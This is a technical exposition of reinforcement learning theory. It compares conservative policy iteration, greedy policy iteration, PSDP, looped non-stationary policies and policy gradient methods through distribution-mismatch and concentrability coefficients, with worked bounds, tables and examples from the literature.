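TRPO and PPO, two widely used policy optimisation methods, also limit how far each update moves the policy. In *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) trace both to conservative policy iteration and warn that its improvement guarantee often fails once a fitted function replaces the true values. Their variant keeps the fitted values below the true ones and chooses α to maximise a lower bound on the improvement that includes the fitting error. The warning applies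 to implementations that compute the step size from fitted values. Kakade and Langford's version estimates the policy advantage from fresh returns, so a poor fit makes the candidate policy worse but does not invalidate the test in step 3.

### When the algorithm stops

Suppose every estimate is accurate to within ε/3, which the learner can ensure with probability at least 1 − δ by taking enough samples. The learner updates the policy only if Â is at least 2ε/3. The true policy advantage is then at least ε/3, and V^π(μ) rises by at least (ε/3)²/(8R) = ε²/(72R). Since V^π(μ) cannot exceed R, the algorithm stops after at most 72R²/ε² calls to the chooser. At that point the last candidate has a policy advantage below ε, and no policy's advantage exceeds the candidate's by more than ε, so OPT is below 2ε.

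For a fixed ε, this limit on the number of calls does not depend on μ, the number of states, or γ. But μ does affect the quality of the result. With restarts only from D on the ten-state chain, the algorithm never improves on "stay put".

### From the coefficient to calls and restarts

Let C be the distribution mismatch coefficient. With OPT below 2ε, the transfer theorem bounds the final gap under D by 2εC/(1 − γ)². To guarantee a gap of at most τ, the learner therefore needs

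ε = τ(1 − γ)²/(2C),

and the limit on calls becomes

72R²/ε² = 288 R²C²/(τ²(1 − γ)⁴).

Doubling the coefficient thus quadruples the number of calls.

Restarts grow faster, because a smaller ε increases both the number of rounds and the number of samples in each. Samples lie between −nR and nR, and after allowing for the bias, their average may be off by another ε/6. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent samples, k samples miss this target with probability at most 2 · exp(−kε²/(72n²R²)). To keep the total probability of failure over all rounds below δ, it is enough to take

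k = (72n²R²/ε²) · ln(144R²/(δε²)).

Multiplying the restarts per call by the number of calls gives a total proportional to n²R⁴/ε⁴, apart from the logarithm. In terms of the final gap τ, this is n²R⁴C⁴/(τ⁴(1 − γ)⁸), so doubling C multiplies the restarts by 16, or slightly more with the logarithm included. This total excludes any data the chooser needs.

The table gives the bounds for R = 1, γ = 0.9, τ = 0.1, two actions and δ = 0.05. A coefficient of 1 corresponds to ideal restarts, and 3.87 to uniform restarts on the ten-state chain.

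| Quantity | C = 1 | C = 3.87 |
|---|---|---|
| Required ε | 0.0005 | 0.00013 |
| Calls to the chooser, at most | 288 million | 4.3 billion |
| Restarts for each estimate | 2.7 × 10¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Restarts for all estimates | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9 × 10²¹ |

These are worst-case bounds. Exact policy iteration solves the same chain in nine rounds. The limit on calls assumes every update makes only the smallest gain the stopping rule allows, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for C = 3.87. With exact estimates and uniform restarts, the first update from "stay put" is guaranteed to gain about 0.001, over four million times as much.

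The limit on calls also rises steeply as γ approaches 1. Moving from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000 even if C stays the same. The conversion fails when the aim is to maximise average reward per step without discounting. It relies on at least a fraction 1 − γ of the occupancy measure coming from μ, but the long-run distribution of states doesn't depend on where the learner began. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) points out that no choice of μ can keep the mismatch bounded in this setting.

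### An experiment that varies the coefficient

Whether a larger coefficient hurts in practice depends on what the learner optimises. *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (Geist, Piot and Pietquin, 2016) reports a test of this on 100 randomly generated decision processes, each with 30 states, four actions and two possible next states per action. The discount factor was 0.99, and a tenth of the states gave a reward. The distribution D put all its weight on one state.

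Since the experimenters knew each process completely, they could compute the ideal distribution d(π⋆, D) and train from the mixture

μ = (1 − α)D + α d(π⋆, D),

where α is now the weight of the ideal distribution. Any state other than the start state that the optimal policy visits has a ratio of exactly 1/α, and the start state has a smaller one, so the coefficient is 1/α. They set it to each whole number from 1 to 25.

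The experiment compared two ways of training the same class of policies. One maximised V^π(μ) directly, and the other minimised the Bellman residual, which for a policy is the largest advantage in each state, averaged over μ. The guarantees for both methods contain the same coefficient. The error was the shortfall from the optimal value under D, divided by that value and averaged over all of training.

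The residual method's error increased greatly with the coefficient, then levelled off where training no longer improved on the initial policy. The method matched direct maximisation only when the coefficient was 1. The error of direct maximisation did not change noticeably over the range.

A likely reason is that direct maximisation learns from all the states its trajectories reach, whereas the residual method weights states by μ alone. In a random process with 30 states, these trajectories soon spread widely, so the ratio of d(π⋆, D) to d(π, μ) may stay small while the ratio of d(π⋆, D) to μ rises to 25.

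Conservative policy iteration is closer to direct maximisation, because each update raises V^π(μ), but Geist and colleagues did not run it. They also computed exact gradients and rescaled them to a fixed length, so a very weak signal from rarely visited states was as useful as a strong one. A learner that has to estimate the signal from samples lacks this advantage. The experiment therefore shows that the coefficient can greatly overstate the final error, but does not measure how the coefficient affects the number of restarts needed.

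### Reusing samples between rounds

The original algorithm discards its samples after every round, even though a small step hardly changes the policy. *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration* (Agarwal, Bullins and Singh, 2022) reuses them, giving older samples gradually less weight and adding a correction for the change in policy since the previous round. It estimates this correction from additional trajectories under a random mixture of the last two policies. This avoids reweighting old trajectories by how likely the new policy would be to produce them, since such weights can become extremely large.

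This method needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε³, instead of the original 1/ε⁴, to bring the best policy advantage within the class below ε. Both counts include the data for choosing the candidates and also grow with the logarithm of the size of the policy class. For a final gap τ, the number of episodes grows as C³/τ³, so raising C from 1 to 3.87 multiplies the bound by about 58, compared with 225 at the original rate. For a restricted class, the bound also keeps Scherrer and Geist's extra term.

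The rate improves to 1/τ² if every policy in the class, and every mixture of those policies, visits the states that the optimal policy visits from D. The learner then needs no restart distribution. But this condition is demanding, and a class that contains "stay put" violates it on the ten-state chain.

### Fewer rounds under variational gradient dominance

*Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Sherman, Koren and Mansour, 2025) reduces the number of rounds by analysing conservative policy iteration as a case of the Frank-Wolfe method, a 1956 algorithm for optimising a function over a restricted set. Frank-Wolfe approximates the function by a linear one at the current point, finds the best point in the set for that approximation, and moves part of the way towards it. Here the points are policies and the function is V^π(μ). Under the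 linear approximation, moving all the way to π′ changes the value by Ā(π′)/(1 − γ), so the chooser solves exactly the linear problem that arises at each step of Frank-Wolfe.

Their assumption is variational gradient dominance. A policy class Π satisfies it with constants ν and ε₀ if, for every π in Π,

max over π′ in Π of V^π′(μ) − V^π(μ) ≤ ν · max over π′ in Π of Ā(π′)/(1 − γ) + ε₀.

In other words, if no small step towards another policy in the class would improve a policy much, that policy must be nearly the best in the class. A poor policy that no such step would improve violates the condition, unless it falls short of the best by at most ε₀.

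The condition holds if the mismatch coefficient is finite (coverage) and the policy class contains a greedy improvement of each of its members (policy completeness). If D = μ as well, the transfer theorem gives the inequality with ν = C/(1 − γ) and ε₀ = 0. If the class is only approximately complete, ε₀ is instead the average shortfall of its best candidates multiplied by C/(1 − γ)².

The converse is false. *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, gives a counterexample. The learner leaves a central state by action u or action b, each of which leads to a different outer state. There it chooses again before returning to the centre, and it incurs a cost of 1 if it repeats its first action. The optimal policy always switches and incurs no cost. But each policy in the class chooses u with some probability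 p that is the same in every state.

Each round trip from the centre has an average cost of p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest at p = ½. The total cost is a convex function of p, so the condition holds with ν = 1 and ε₀ = 0, although the class is not complete and does not contain the optimal policy. Full greedy steps within the class alternate forever between its two worst members, "always u" and "always b", whereas sufficiently small mixture steps approach p = ½. Earlier guarantees that rely on a form of completeness have an error term here of at least ten times the largest possible loss.

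In normalised values with R = 1 and an exact chooser, Sherman and colleagues bound the gap to the best policy in the class after K rounds by

8(2ν² + 1)/((1 − γ)²K) + ε₀.

The number of rounds now grows as 1/τ instead of 1/τ². With D = μ, a complete class, C = 3.87, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, about 24 million calls are enough, compared with 4.3 billion before. The dependence on C is still quadratic, through ν. If D differs from μ, the learner also has to transfer the result from one to the other.

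They attribute the faster rate to a new step size, 2ν/(k + 2) in round k. In this example, that step exceeds 1 for the first 75 rounds, so the update is not a valid mixture unless the learner caps the step. But Kakade and Langford's step achieves the same rate. It gains at least Ā²/(8R) per round, and when ε₀ = 0, the condition implies that the best Ā is at least (1 − γ)/ν times the remaining gap E. Each round therefore reduces E by at least (1 − γ)²E²/(8Rν²), which leaves a gap of at most 8Rν²/((1 − γ)²K) after K rounds. The rate improves because a large gap implies a large available advantage, whereas the original count assumes the smallest gain in every round. Both arguments require the condition to hold for the mixtures the algorithm produces as well as for the original members of the class.

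Storage is another obstacle. After K updates, the current policy is a mixture of up to K + 1 policies, and storing them all soon becomes impractical with neural networks. Sherman and colleagues also analyse a version that fits a single network to the mixture after each update and never stores more than two networks. Its optimisation error falls more slowly, as 1/K^(2/3), and the fitting adds further errors.

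Unlike C, ν can be estimated during training, by comparing the remaining gap with the best improvement a second network finds. In four small control and video-game tasks, with ten runs each, the estimates stayed moderate and fell to about 1 or below as training converged. These runs used a related algorithm, and the researchers measured the gap from the best value each run reached. A run that settled on a poor policy could therefore produce a small estimate of ν, and the loss would appear in ε₀ instead.

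## Why greedy policy iteration needs a stronger coefficient

Conservative policy iteration may need billions of calls because each update changes the policy so little. Greedy policy iteration switches entirely to the new policy each round and needs only about log(R/ε)/(1 − γ) rounds, but its guarantee depends on how well training covers the states that other policies visit, including policies much worse than π⋆.

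### How an error spreads

In round k + 1 the learner draws states from μ and picks a policy π_{k+1} that is nearly greedy for the current policy π_k. Write V_k and Q_k for the values of π_k, and V⋆ for the optimal value. The shortfall of the new policy in state s is

e_{k+1}(s) = max over a of Q_k(s, a) − Q_k(s, π_{k+1}(s)).

It is never negative, and its average over μ is at most ε. Let (P_k f)(s) be the expected value of f one step after s under π_k, and define P⋆ f the same way for π⋆. The gap V⋆ − V_{k+1} is then at most the sum of three terms.

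1. The greedy step assumes that the learner will receive V_k after its first action, whereas π⋆ receives V⋆. This contributes γP⋆(V⋆ − V_k).
2. If the learner did return to π_k after one action, the action of π_{k+1} would be at most e_{k+1} worse than that of π⋆.
3. The learner actually goes on using π_{k+1}, so it receives V_{k+1} instead of V_k. This contributes γP_{k+1}(V_k − V_{k+1}).

The third term can be positive, because an approximately greedy policy may be worse than the old one. Its actions have an advantage over π_k of at least −e_{k+1}, so by the performance difference lemma V_k − V_{k+1} is at most the discounted sum of e_{k+1} over the states that π_{k+1} visits. Adding the three terms gives

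V⋆ − V_{k+1} ≤ γP⋆(V⋆ − V_k) + Σ_{j≥0} γ^j (P_{k+1})^j e_{k+1}.

Substituting this inequality into itself, back to the first round, gives

V⋆ − V_k ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{k−1} Σ_{j≥0} γ^{i+j} (P⋆)^i (P_{k−i})^j e_{k−i} + γ^k R.

An error from i rounds ago therefore counts in the states that a trajectory from D reaches by following π⋆ for i steps and then π_{k−i} for j more. The policy π_{k−i} itself depends on the errors, so nobody knows in advance where it leads. The usual remedy is to allow for every possibility. Let c(i) be the largest ratio to μ, over all states and all sequences of i policies, of the state distribution after following that sequence from D. Each term in the double sum is then at most γ^{i+j} c(i+j) ε. There are n + 1 ways to split n steps between i and j, so

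V⋆(D) − V_k(D) ≤ C^(2,1,0) · ε/(1 − γ)² + γ^k R, where C^(2,1,0) = (1 − γ)² Σ_n (n + 1) γ^n c(n).

Scherrer named the coefficient C^(2,1,0). Its weights (1 − γ)²(n + 1)γ^n add up to one, so it is a weighted average of the c(n).

### A case where greedy iteration never improves

The extra requirement reflects a real limit of greedy policy iteration, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose R = 1, γ = 0.9 and D always starts in a state called home. The learner can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 per step, or move to state A or state B for no reward. It can never leave A or B, where a good action gives a reward of 0.5 per step and a bad one gives none. The optimal policy stays at home and has value 0.6. Let μ give probability 0.98 to home and 0.01 each to A and B.

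Suppose the first policy moves from home to B, takes the bad action in B and takes the good one in A. Home is then worth 0 and A is worth 0.5. In the next round, staying at home for one step scores 0.06 and moving to A scores 0.45, so the greedy choice is A. If the new policy also takes the good action in B but the bad one in A, its only error is 0.05 in a state with probability 0.01, so ε is 0.0005. Home is again worth 0, because the new policy moves to A, which is now worth 0. The next round can make the same mistake with A and B exchanged, and this can repeat forever.

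Greedy iteration thus loses 0.6 in every round, even though the average error is only 0.0005. The mismatch coefficient is only 1/0.98, or about 1.02, because π⋆ never leaves home, so a small mismatch coefficient does not rule out this loss. By contrast, c(i) is 100 from the first step on, because some policy moves the learner to A at once, and C^(2,1,0) is about 99. With a chooser of the same accuracy ε, conservative policy iteration would end within 0.102 of the optimum.

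### From single transitions to sequences of policies

Munos introduced the first coefficient of this kind in 2003, for approximate policy iteration. As Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, it is the largest ratio of a transition probability to the probability that μ gives the next state. This coefficient, pushforward concentrability, equals N when μ is uniform over N states and at least one transition is certain.

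*Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) instead uses discounted sums of c(i), which can be far smaller. For example, if every policy permutes the N states and the start distribution is uniform, the earlier coefficient is N because every transition is deterministic, but every c(i) is 1 because the distribution stays uniform. The definition of c(i) allows a different policy at every step because the error bound for approximate value iteration contains the transitions of π_{k+1}, π_{k+2} and so on in succession. The bound for greedy policy iteration needs only π⋆ followed by one repeated policy.

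Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári use such structure in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (2010). They take the worst case once for the whole sum, with at most one free policy per round, instead of choosing a new worst sequence of policies for every number of steps. They also replace the maximum ratio with its root mean square under μ. If a policy always ends up in the same one of N equally likely restart states, the maximum ratio is N and the root mean square is √N.

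That comparison overstates the gain, because the errors must then also be small in root mean square, and for such errors Munos's bound already grows only with the square root of his coefficient. The refinement helps when a policy seldom visits the states with high ratios. For example, if it spends one per cent of its time in a state with a ratio of 100, and the ratio elsewhere is about 1, the root mean square of the ratio is about 1.4, while the square root of its maximum is 10.

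Their bound also shows that late errors matter most, because an error from i rounds ago is multiplied by γ^i. They ran value iteration on a chain of 100 states, using either a constant sample size or one that grew from round to round. The growing sample size gave a lower final error with almost the same total number of samples.

### Four coefficients in order

Scherrer's comparison includes two more coefficients, which lie between the mismatch coefficient, which he writes C(π⋆), and C^(2,1,0). Let c⋆(i) be the largest ratio, over all states, of a state's probability after following π⋆ for exactly i steps from D to its probability under μ. The table lists the coefficients from the weakest requirement to the strongest, with their values on the ten-state chain for γ = 0.9.

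| Coefficient | Definition | Uniform μ | μ = d(π⋆, D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C(π⋆) | ‖d(π⋆, D)/μ‖∞ | 3.87 | 1 |
| C¹(π⋆) | (1 − γ) Σ γ^i c⋆(i) | 10 | 10 |
| C^(1,0) | (1 − γ) Σ γ^i c(i) | 10 | 18 |
| C^(2,1,0) | (1 − γ)² Σ (i + 1) γ^i c(i) | 10 | 21.6 |

C(π⋆) averages the optimal policy's visits over time and then takes the largest ratio. C¹(π⋆) takes the largest ratio at every step and then averages, so it is never smaller than C(π⋆). C^(1,0) is at least as large as C¹(π⋆) because it covers every sequence of policies, including π⋆ repeated. C^(1,0) is also at most C^(2,1,0)/(1 − γ), so it is finite whenever C^(2,1,0) is. The converse fails if c(i) grows like 1/(i²γ^i), because the sum in C^(1,0) then behaves like Σ 1/i², which converges, while the sum in C^(2,1,0) behaves like Σ 1/i, which diverges.

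Adding a dead end to the ten-state chain shows how the middle two coefficients differ. Suppose the learner can also step from state 1 into an eleventh state, which gives no reward and has probability zero under μ. The optimal policy never goes there, so C(π⋆) and C¹(π⋆) keep their values, but the other two coefficients become infinite.

The first coefficient, C(π⋆), can be finite when the second, C¹(π⋆), is infinite. For example, let the states be the natural numbers, let D start at 0, and let π⋆ move from i to i + 1 with certainty. Take the ideal restart distribution μ = d(π⋆, D), which gives state i probability (1 − γ)γ^i. Then C(π⋆) = 1. After i steps the optimal policy is always in state i, so c⋆(i) = 1/((1 − γ)γ^i). Each term (1 − γ)γ^i c⋆(i) of C¹(π⋆) therefore equals 1, and the sum over infinitely many states is infinite. On the ten-state chain, each state contributes 1 by the same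 calculation, which gives the 10 in the table.

The learner can keep C¹(π⋆) finite by giving distant states more weight. In any process, let μ mix the state distributions of π⋆ at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, with weight (1 − √γ)γ^{i/2} on step i. Then c⋆(i) is at most the inverse of that weight, and C¹(π⋆) is at most (1 + √γ)/(1 − √γ), or about 38 for γ = 0.9. On the walk, this change raises C(π⋆) only from 1 to 1.95. Scherrer is therefore wrong that for some processes no restart distribution makes C¹(π⋆) finite.

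His statement does hold for the two stronger coefficients. Scherrer (2013), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, gives an example with infinitely many actions, each leading to a different state. Since μ cannot give all of these states a probability above some fixed positive number, c(1) is infinite. Two actions are enough to make C^(1,0) infinite for every γ of ½ or more, if every action leads to a new state, as in a branching tree. After i steps there are 2^i possible states, and any μ gives at least one of them a probability of 2^(−i) or less, so c(i) is at least 2^i.

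The stronger coefficients are also hard to work out in practice. Santos and colleagues point out that these coefficients depend on every state that any policy can reach from D, so even an expert who knows which states matter cannot easily tell which μ would make the coefficients small. Working out C(π⋆) requires knowing only the visits of one policy, π⋆.

### Policy search by dynamic programming

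Greedy iteration chooses a policy on the assumption that it will act for one step, and then uses it at every step. *Policy search by dynamic programming* (PSDP; Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues, 2003) avoids this inconsistency by working backwards through a problem's H steps and learning a separate policy for each. It needs a baseline distribution that shows roughly how often a good policy visits each state.

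1. The learner restarts in states for step H, the last step, and chooses the policy π_H with the highest average reward there.
2. It restarts in states for step H − 1, tries an action and then follows π_H. It chooses the policy π_{H−1} whose actions lead to the highest total.
3. It continues in this way back to step 1. After each trial action it follows the policies it has already learned, and it never changes them.

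Scherrer's version for an infinite horizon uses a single μ and has no fixed number of rounds. After k rounds, the learner has a sequence σ_k that uses π_k for the first action, π_{k−1} for the second, and so on, ending with π_1. Let V_{σ_k} be the value of σ_k, counting only the rewards from these k steps. The next policy, π_{k+1}, is nearly greedy for V_{σ_k} and goes at the front of the sequence. Rewards are never negative here, so later actions cannot reduce the total. In practice, the learner can repeat the sequence.

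The three terms of the greedy recursion now reduce to two. When the learner chooses π_{k+1}, it assumes that it will follow σ_k after one action, and this is exactly what it then does. The third term disappears, which leaves

V⋆ − V_{σ_{k+1}} ≤ γP⋆(V⋆ − V_{σ_k}) + e_{k+1},

and therefore

V⋆ − V_{σ_k} ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{k−1} γ^i (P⋆)^i e_{k−i} + γ^k R.

Only the optimal policy's transitions remain in the sum. When the starting state is drawn from D, the i-th term is at most γ^i c⋆(i) ε, so the sum is at most C¹(π⋆) · ε/(1 − γ). This bound has only one factor of 1/(1 − γ) because the error is already averaged over μ.

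The mismatch coefficient gives a second bound. The discounted distribution γ^i D(P⋆)^i is one part of d(π⋆, D)/(1 − γ), so each term is at most C(π⋆) · ε/(1 − γ). With k terms, where k is about log(R/ε)/(1 − γ), the total is at most about C(π⋆) · ε · log(R/ε)/(1 − γ)². The extra factor k appears because the bound allows each round's error to fall in a different state.

In the example with home, A and B, PSDP avoids the cycle. The learner stays at home in the first round because 0.06 is the highest immediate reward there. Staying remains best in every later round because the learner keeps the value it has already built up. C¹(π⋆) is 1.02, so with the same ε of 0.0005 the loss is at most about 0.005 once γ^k R is negligible.

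All these guarantees assume the learner can find a nearly greedy policy in every round. With a restricted class, the usual assumption is policy completeness. Under policy completeness and a finite-horizon coverage condition, Krishnamurthy and colleagues give a guarantee for PSDP with polynomially many samples.

### Rounds and memory

PSDP needs no more rounds than greedy iteration, but it has to store every policy, about 460 of them when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01R. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) proposes a scheme with fixed memory, in which the learner keeps only the last m policies and runs them in a loop, newest first. With m = 1, the scheme is greedy iteration.

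When the learner chooses π_{k+1}, it again assumes that the old loop will follow. The new loop uses the same policies as the old loop for the next m − 1 steps, then uses π_{k+1} again where the old loop would have used the discarded policy. Other policies' transitions therefore enter the bound only with a factor γ^m, through the coefficient C^(2,m,m), which is a weighted average of c(m), c(m + 1) and so on.

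The last column of the table applies the bounds to the ten-state chain with uniform restarts and γ = 0.9. For every scheme except the conservative one, the bound also contains the term γ^k R, which falls below ε after the stated number of rounds.

| Scheme | Bound on the gap under D | Rounds | Policies stored | Ten-state chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy iteration | C^(2,1,0) ε/(1 − γ)² | log(R/ε)/(1 − γ) | 1 | 1,000ε |
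| Conservative iteration | 2C(π⋆) ε/(1 − γ)² | at most 72R²/ε² | one per round | 775ε |
| PSDP, infinite horizon | C¹(π⋆) ε/(1 − γ) | log(R/ε)/(1 − γ) | one per round | 100ε |
| Loop of m policies | [C¹(π⋆) + γ^m C^(2,m,m)/(1 − γ^m)] ε/(1 − γ) | log(R/ε)/(1 − γ) | m | 104ε for m = 30 |

To guarantee a gap of 0.1 on this chain with R = 1, PSDP needs 29 rounds with ε = 0.0005. Greedy iteration also needs 29 rounds, but its ε must be ten times smaller. Conservative iteration may need 4.3 billion rounds.

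The difference also affects the number of samples needed. Suppose each round needs a number of restarts proportional to 1/ε², as when the learner selects the best of finitely many policies. With PSDP, the total number of restarts for a final gap τ then grows as C¹(π⋆)²/τ², ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the coefficient multiplies the restarts by about four, compared with sixteen for the value estimates in conservative iteration.

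Scherrer also analysed conservative iteration using the proof technique for the greedy scheme. The number of rounds then grows as log(R/ε)/ε instead of 1/ε², but the bound contains C^(1,0) and a third factor of 1/(1 − γ). Greedy iteration also has an alternative bound, with C^(1,0) in place of C^(2,1,0) and an extra factor of log(R/ε).

A longer loop brings the fixed-memory scheme closer to PSDP only if C^(2,m,m) is finite. In the example with home, A and B, a loop of 30 policies guarantees a loss of at most about 0.027. If μ gave A and B zero probability, this bound would be infinite for every m, while PSDP's bound would hardly change.

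### A loss that remains with full coverage

Mistakenly using a one-step choice at every step leads to a loss even when the learner's errors are small in every state. If each value estimate is within ε of the truth everywhere, the eventual loss of greedy policy iteration is at most 2γε/(1 − γ)², which is 180ε for γ = 0.9. Scherrer and Lesner point out that an example in Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's textbook attains this bound for policy iteration, and they prove that the same example attains it for value iteration. Many people had thought the bound was too pessimistic for practical use because it is so large.

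The states in the example are 1, 2, 3 and so on. Moving from i to i − 1 costs nothing, and so does remaining in state 1, but staying in any other state i costs ℓ_i per step. The optimal policy always moves and loses nothing. Suppose the current policy stays in state k and moves everywhere else. State k then has a loss of ℓ_k, and state k + 1 a loss of γℓ_k. Let the estimate be ε too low in state k and ε too high in state k + 1. From state k + 1, staying and moving now look equally good if

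ℓ_{k+1} = γℓ_k + 2γε/(1 − γ).

The greedy step then corrects the mistake in state k but may choose to stay in state k + 1. The single bad state moves outwards by one each round, and the loss there rises towards 2γε/(1 − γ)². This loss comes arbitrarily close to the bound, provided ε is small enough for these losses to fit within the range of rewards.

Running the last m policies in a loop reduces the bound to 2γε/((1 − γ)(1 − γ^m)). With γ = 0.9, the bound falls from 180ε for one policy to about 44ε for five, and approaches 18ε for very long loops. A process can therefore be easier to solve approximately with a policy that changes over time, even if it has an optimal stationary policy. In *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*, Lesner and Scherrer (2013) extended this improvement to a family of methods that includes value and policy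 iteration, and constructed a deterministic process that attains the new bound.

### The schemes on random problems

Scherrer (2014) compared the schemes on Garnet problems, which are randomly generated decision processes. The 27 settings combined 50, 100 or 200 states with 2, 5 or 10 actions and 1, 2 or 10 possible next states per action. He generated 30 problems for each setting and ran every method 30 times on each problem, with 100 iterations per run, γ = 0.99 and a uniform μ. To produce errors, he added noise to the true values and fitted them with a linear function that had one feature for every ten states. The methods then chose greedy policies using the fitted values.

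The original conservative algorithm was too slow to include. In a trial on a problem with 100 states, it ran for several million iterations before it stopped. Scherrer replaced it with two faster variants, one with a fixed step of 0.1 and one that searched for a good step size in each round.

Greedy iteration had the highest average loss and varied most from run to run. PSDP and the two conservative variants had similar average losses, but PSDP varied much less, and Scherrer judged it the best method overall. The conservative variant with a step-size search usually settled in fewer than ten iterations. As the loop length increased from 5 to 10 to 30 policies, the results came closer to PSDP's, and the 30-policy loop did better overall than the conservative variants.

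Another method took steps of 0.1, like the first conservative variant, but drew its states from μ instead of from the states the current policy visits. It did only slightly worse than that variant, so small steps alone seem to account for much of the improvement over greedy iteration.

The differences between the methods shrank as the number of possible next states grew. When each action can lead to ten random states, every policy soon spreads the learner over much of the state space. No sequence of policies can then concentrate the learner in a few states, so the c(i) stay small and the four coefficients get closer to each other. In deterministic problems, a policy can lead the learner from many starting states to the same state.

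This fits the theory, although Scherrer did not calculate the coefficients for these problems. With uniform restarts and at most 200 states, no coefficient can exceed 200, so the experiment could not test the cases in which only the stronger coefficients are infinite. It also stopped well before PSDP's bound becomes informative, since with γ = 0.99 the term γ^k R is still 0.37R after 100 iterations. Either PSDP did far better than its guarantee, or the loop over its policies made up for the missing steps.

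Scherrer's main caveat about the comparison is that it assumes the same ε for every scheme, although the problems they solve in each round are not equally hard. Greedy iteration searches among deterministic policies and conservative iteration among mixtures. Conservative iteration also averages its errors over the distribution of states the current policy visits, which takes more work to sample than μ.

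How small ε can be also depends on the method used for the greedy step. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (Farahmand, Precup and colleagues, 2014) uses a classifier to pick the action and weights each mistake by the value it loses, so mistakes barely count in states where all actions are almost equally good. A classifier that weights all mistakes equally may choose the best action in more states and still have a larger ε.

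## Policy gradient methods, and when the ratio drops out of their convergence rates

A policy gradient method describes the policy by numerical parameters and repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises its value fastest. If the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, the slope of V^π(μ) with respect to π(a | s) is

∂V^π(μ)/∂π(a | s) = d(π, μ)(s) · Q^π(s, a)/(1 − γ).

The policy gradient weights each state by its occupancy under the current policy, so a state that the policy seldom visits has little influence on the direction of the update, even if a better action there would help a lot.

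### Stalling under the start distribution

Kakade and Langford illustrate the problem with a chain of n states and a goal at the right-hand end. In each state, two actions move the learner left and one moves it right. A policy that picks actions uniformly at random takes 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps on average to get from the leftmost state to the goal. Let h_k be the average time to get from state k to state k + 1. In the leftmost state, only one action in three makes progress, so h₁ = 3. In any later state, two actions in three send the learner back one state, so h_k = 3 + 2h_{k−1}. Each state therefore takes more than twice as long to pass as the one before, and adding up these times gives the formula.

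With 50 states, the learner needs about 3 × 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and until then any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. That estimate is accurate in size, since the true gradient is tiny, but it gives no information about the gradient's direction.

Their second example has two states, i and j, and concerns the average reward per step. The initial policy spends about 80 per cent of its time in i and 20 per cent in j. Gradient ascent soon makes the learner stay longer in i, which reduces its visits to j and slows learning there. The probability of being in j falls from 0.2 to about 10⁻⁷, and the average reward stays close to 1 for millions of time units before it improves. This happens even with exact gradients and very small steps. A learner that estimated the gradient from samples would also have to wait for the rare visits to j.

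Agarwal and colleagues prove a more general version for a chain of H + 2 states with four actions and γ = H/(H + 1). Suppose the policy gives every action a positive probability, but in every state gives the action that leads towards the reward a probability below ¼. For large H, the norm of the gradient is then at most (1/3)^(H/4), although the policy falls short of the optimal value by roughly an eighth of the range of values or more. With H = 600, the gradient is below 10⁻⁷¹. Higher derivatives, up to an order that grows like H/log H, are just as small, so they don't help methods that use curvature to escape flat regions.

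These results concern methods that look for a small gradient. Algorithms that explore deliberately can solve the same chain with polynomially many samples.

### Gradient domination

A small gradient is a useful sign of a good policy only if training covers the right states. Let G be the largest slope of V^π(μ) in the direction of any other policy, max over π′ of (π′ − π) · ∇V^π(μ). The gradient formula gives

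G = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s d(π, μ)(s) m(s),

where m(s) is again the largest advantage in state s. This is the best average advantage from the transfer theorem, divided by 1 − γ. The theorem therefore becomes

V^π⋆(D) − V^π(D) ≤ C/(1 − γ) · G,

where C is the distribution mismatch coefficient. Optimisation theorists call such an inequality gradient domination. V^π(μ) is not a concave function of the policy, so gradient ascent could in principle stop at a poor policy, but with a finite C every policy with zero slope is optimal. The learner follows the gradient under μ, and the guarantee holds under D.

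Agarwal and colleagues combine this inequality with a standard bound on how quickly the slope falls under projected gradient ascent, which takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest valid set of action probabilities. Their values are unnormalised, so a gap of ε in their units is a normalised gap of τ = (1 − γ)ε when R = 1. The table gives their bounds for exact gradients in both units. The last column applies them to the ten-state chain from earlier sections, with two actions, γ = 0.9, uniform restarts where the method uses μ, and τ = 0.1.

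| Method | Iterations for a gap of ε | Iterations for a normalised gap of τ | Ten-state chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient ascent | 64γ\|S\|\|A\|C²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²) | 64γ\|S\|\|A\|C²/((1 − γ)⁴τ²) | 17 billion |
| Softmax gradient ascent with a log barrier | 320\|S\|²\|A\|²C²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²) | 320\|S\|²\|A\|²C²/((1 − γ)⁴τ²) | 1.9 trillion |
| Natural policy gradient | 2/((1 − γ)²ε) | 2/((1 − γ)τ) | 200 |

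Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For projected gradient ascent, two of the six factors of 1/(1 − γ) come from gradient domination, three from the curvature of the value function and one from the range of unnormalised values. C appears squared because the slope falls only as one over the square root of the number of iterations. The bound applies to the best policy found during the run, which may not be the last one. Xiao later improved the rate to one proportional to |S||A|C²/((1 − γ)⁵ε), which removes one factor of 1/ε but keeps C².

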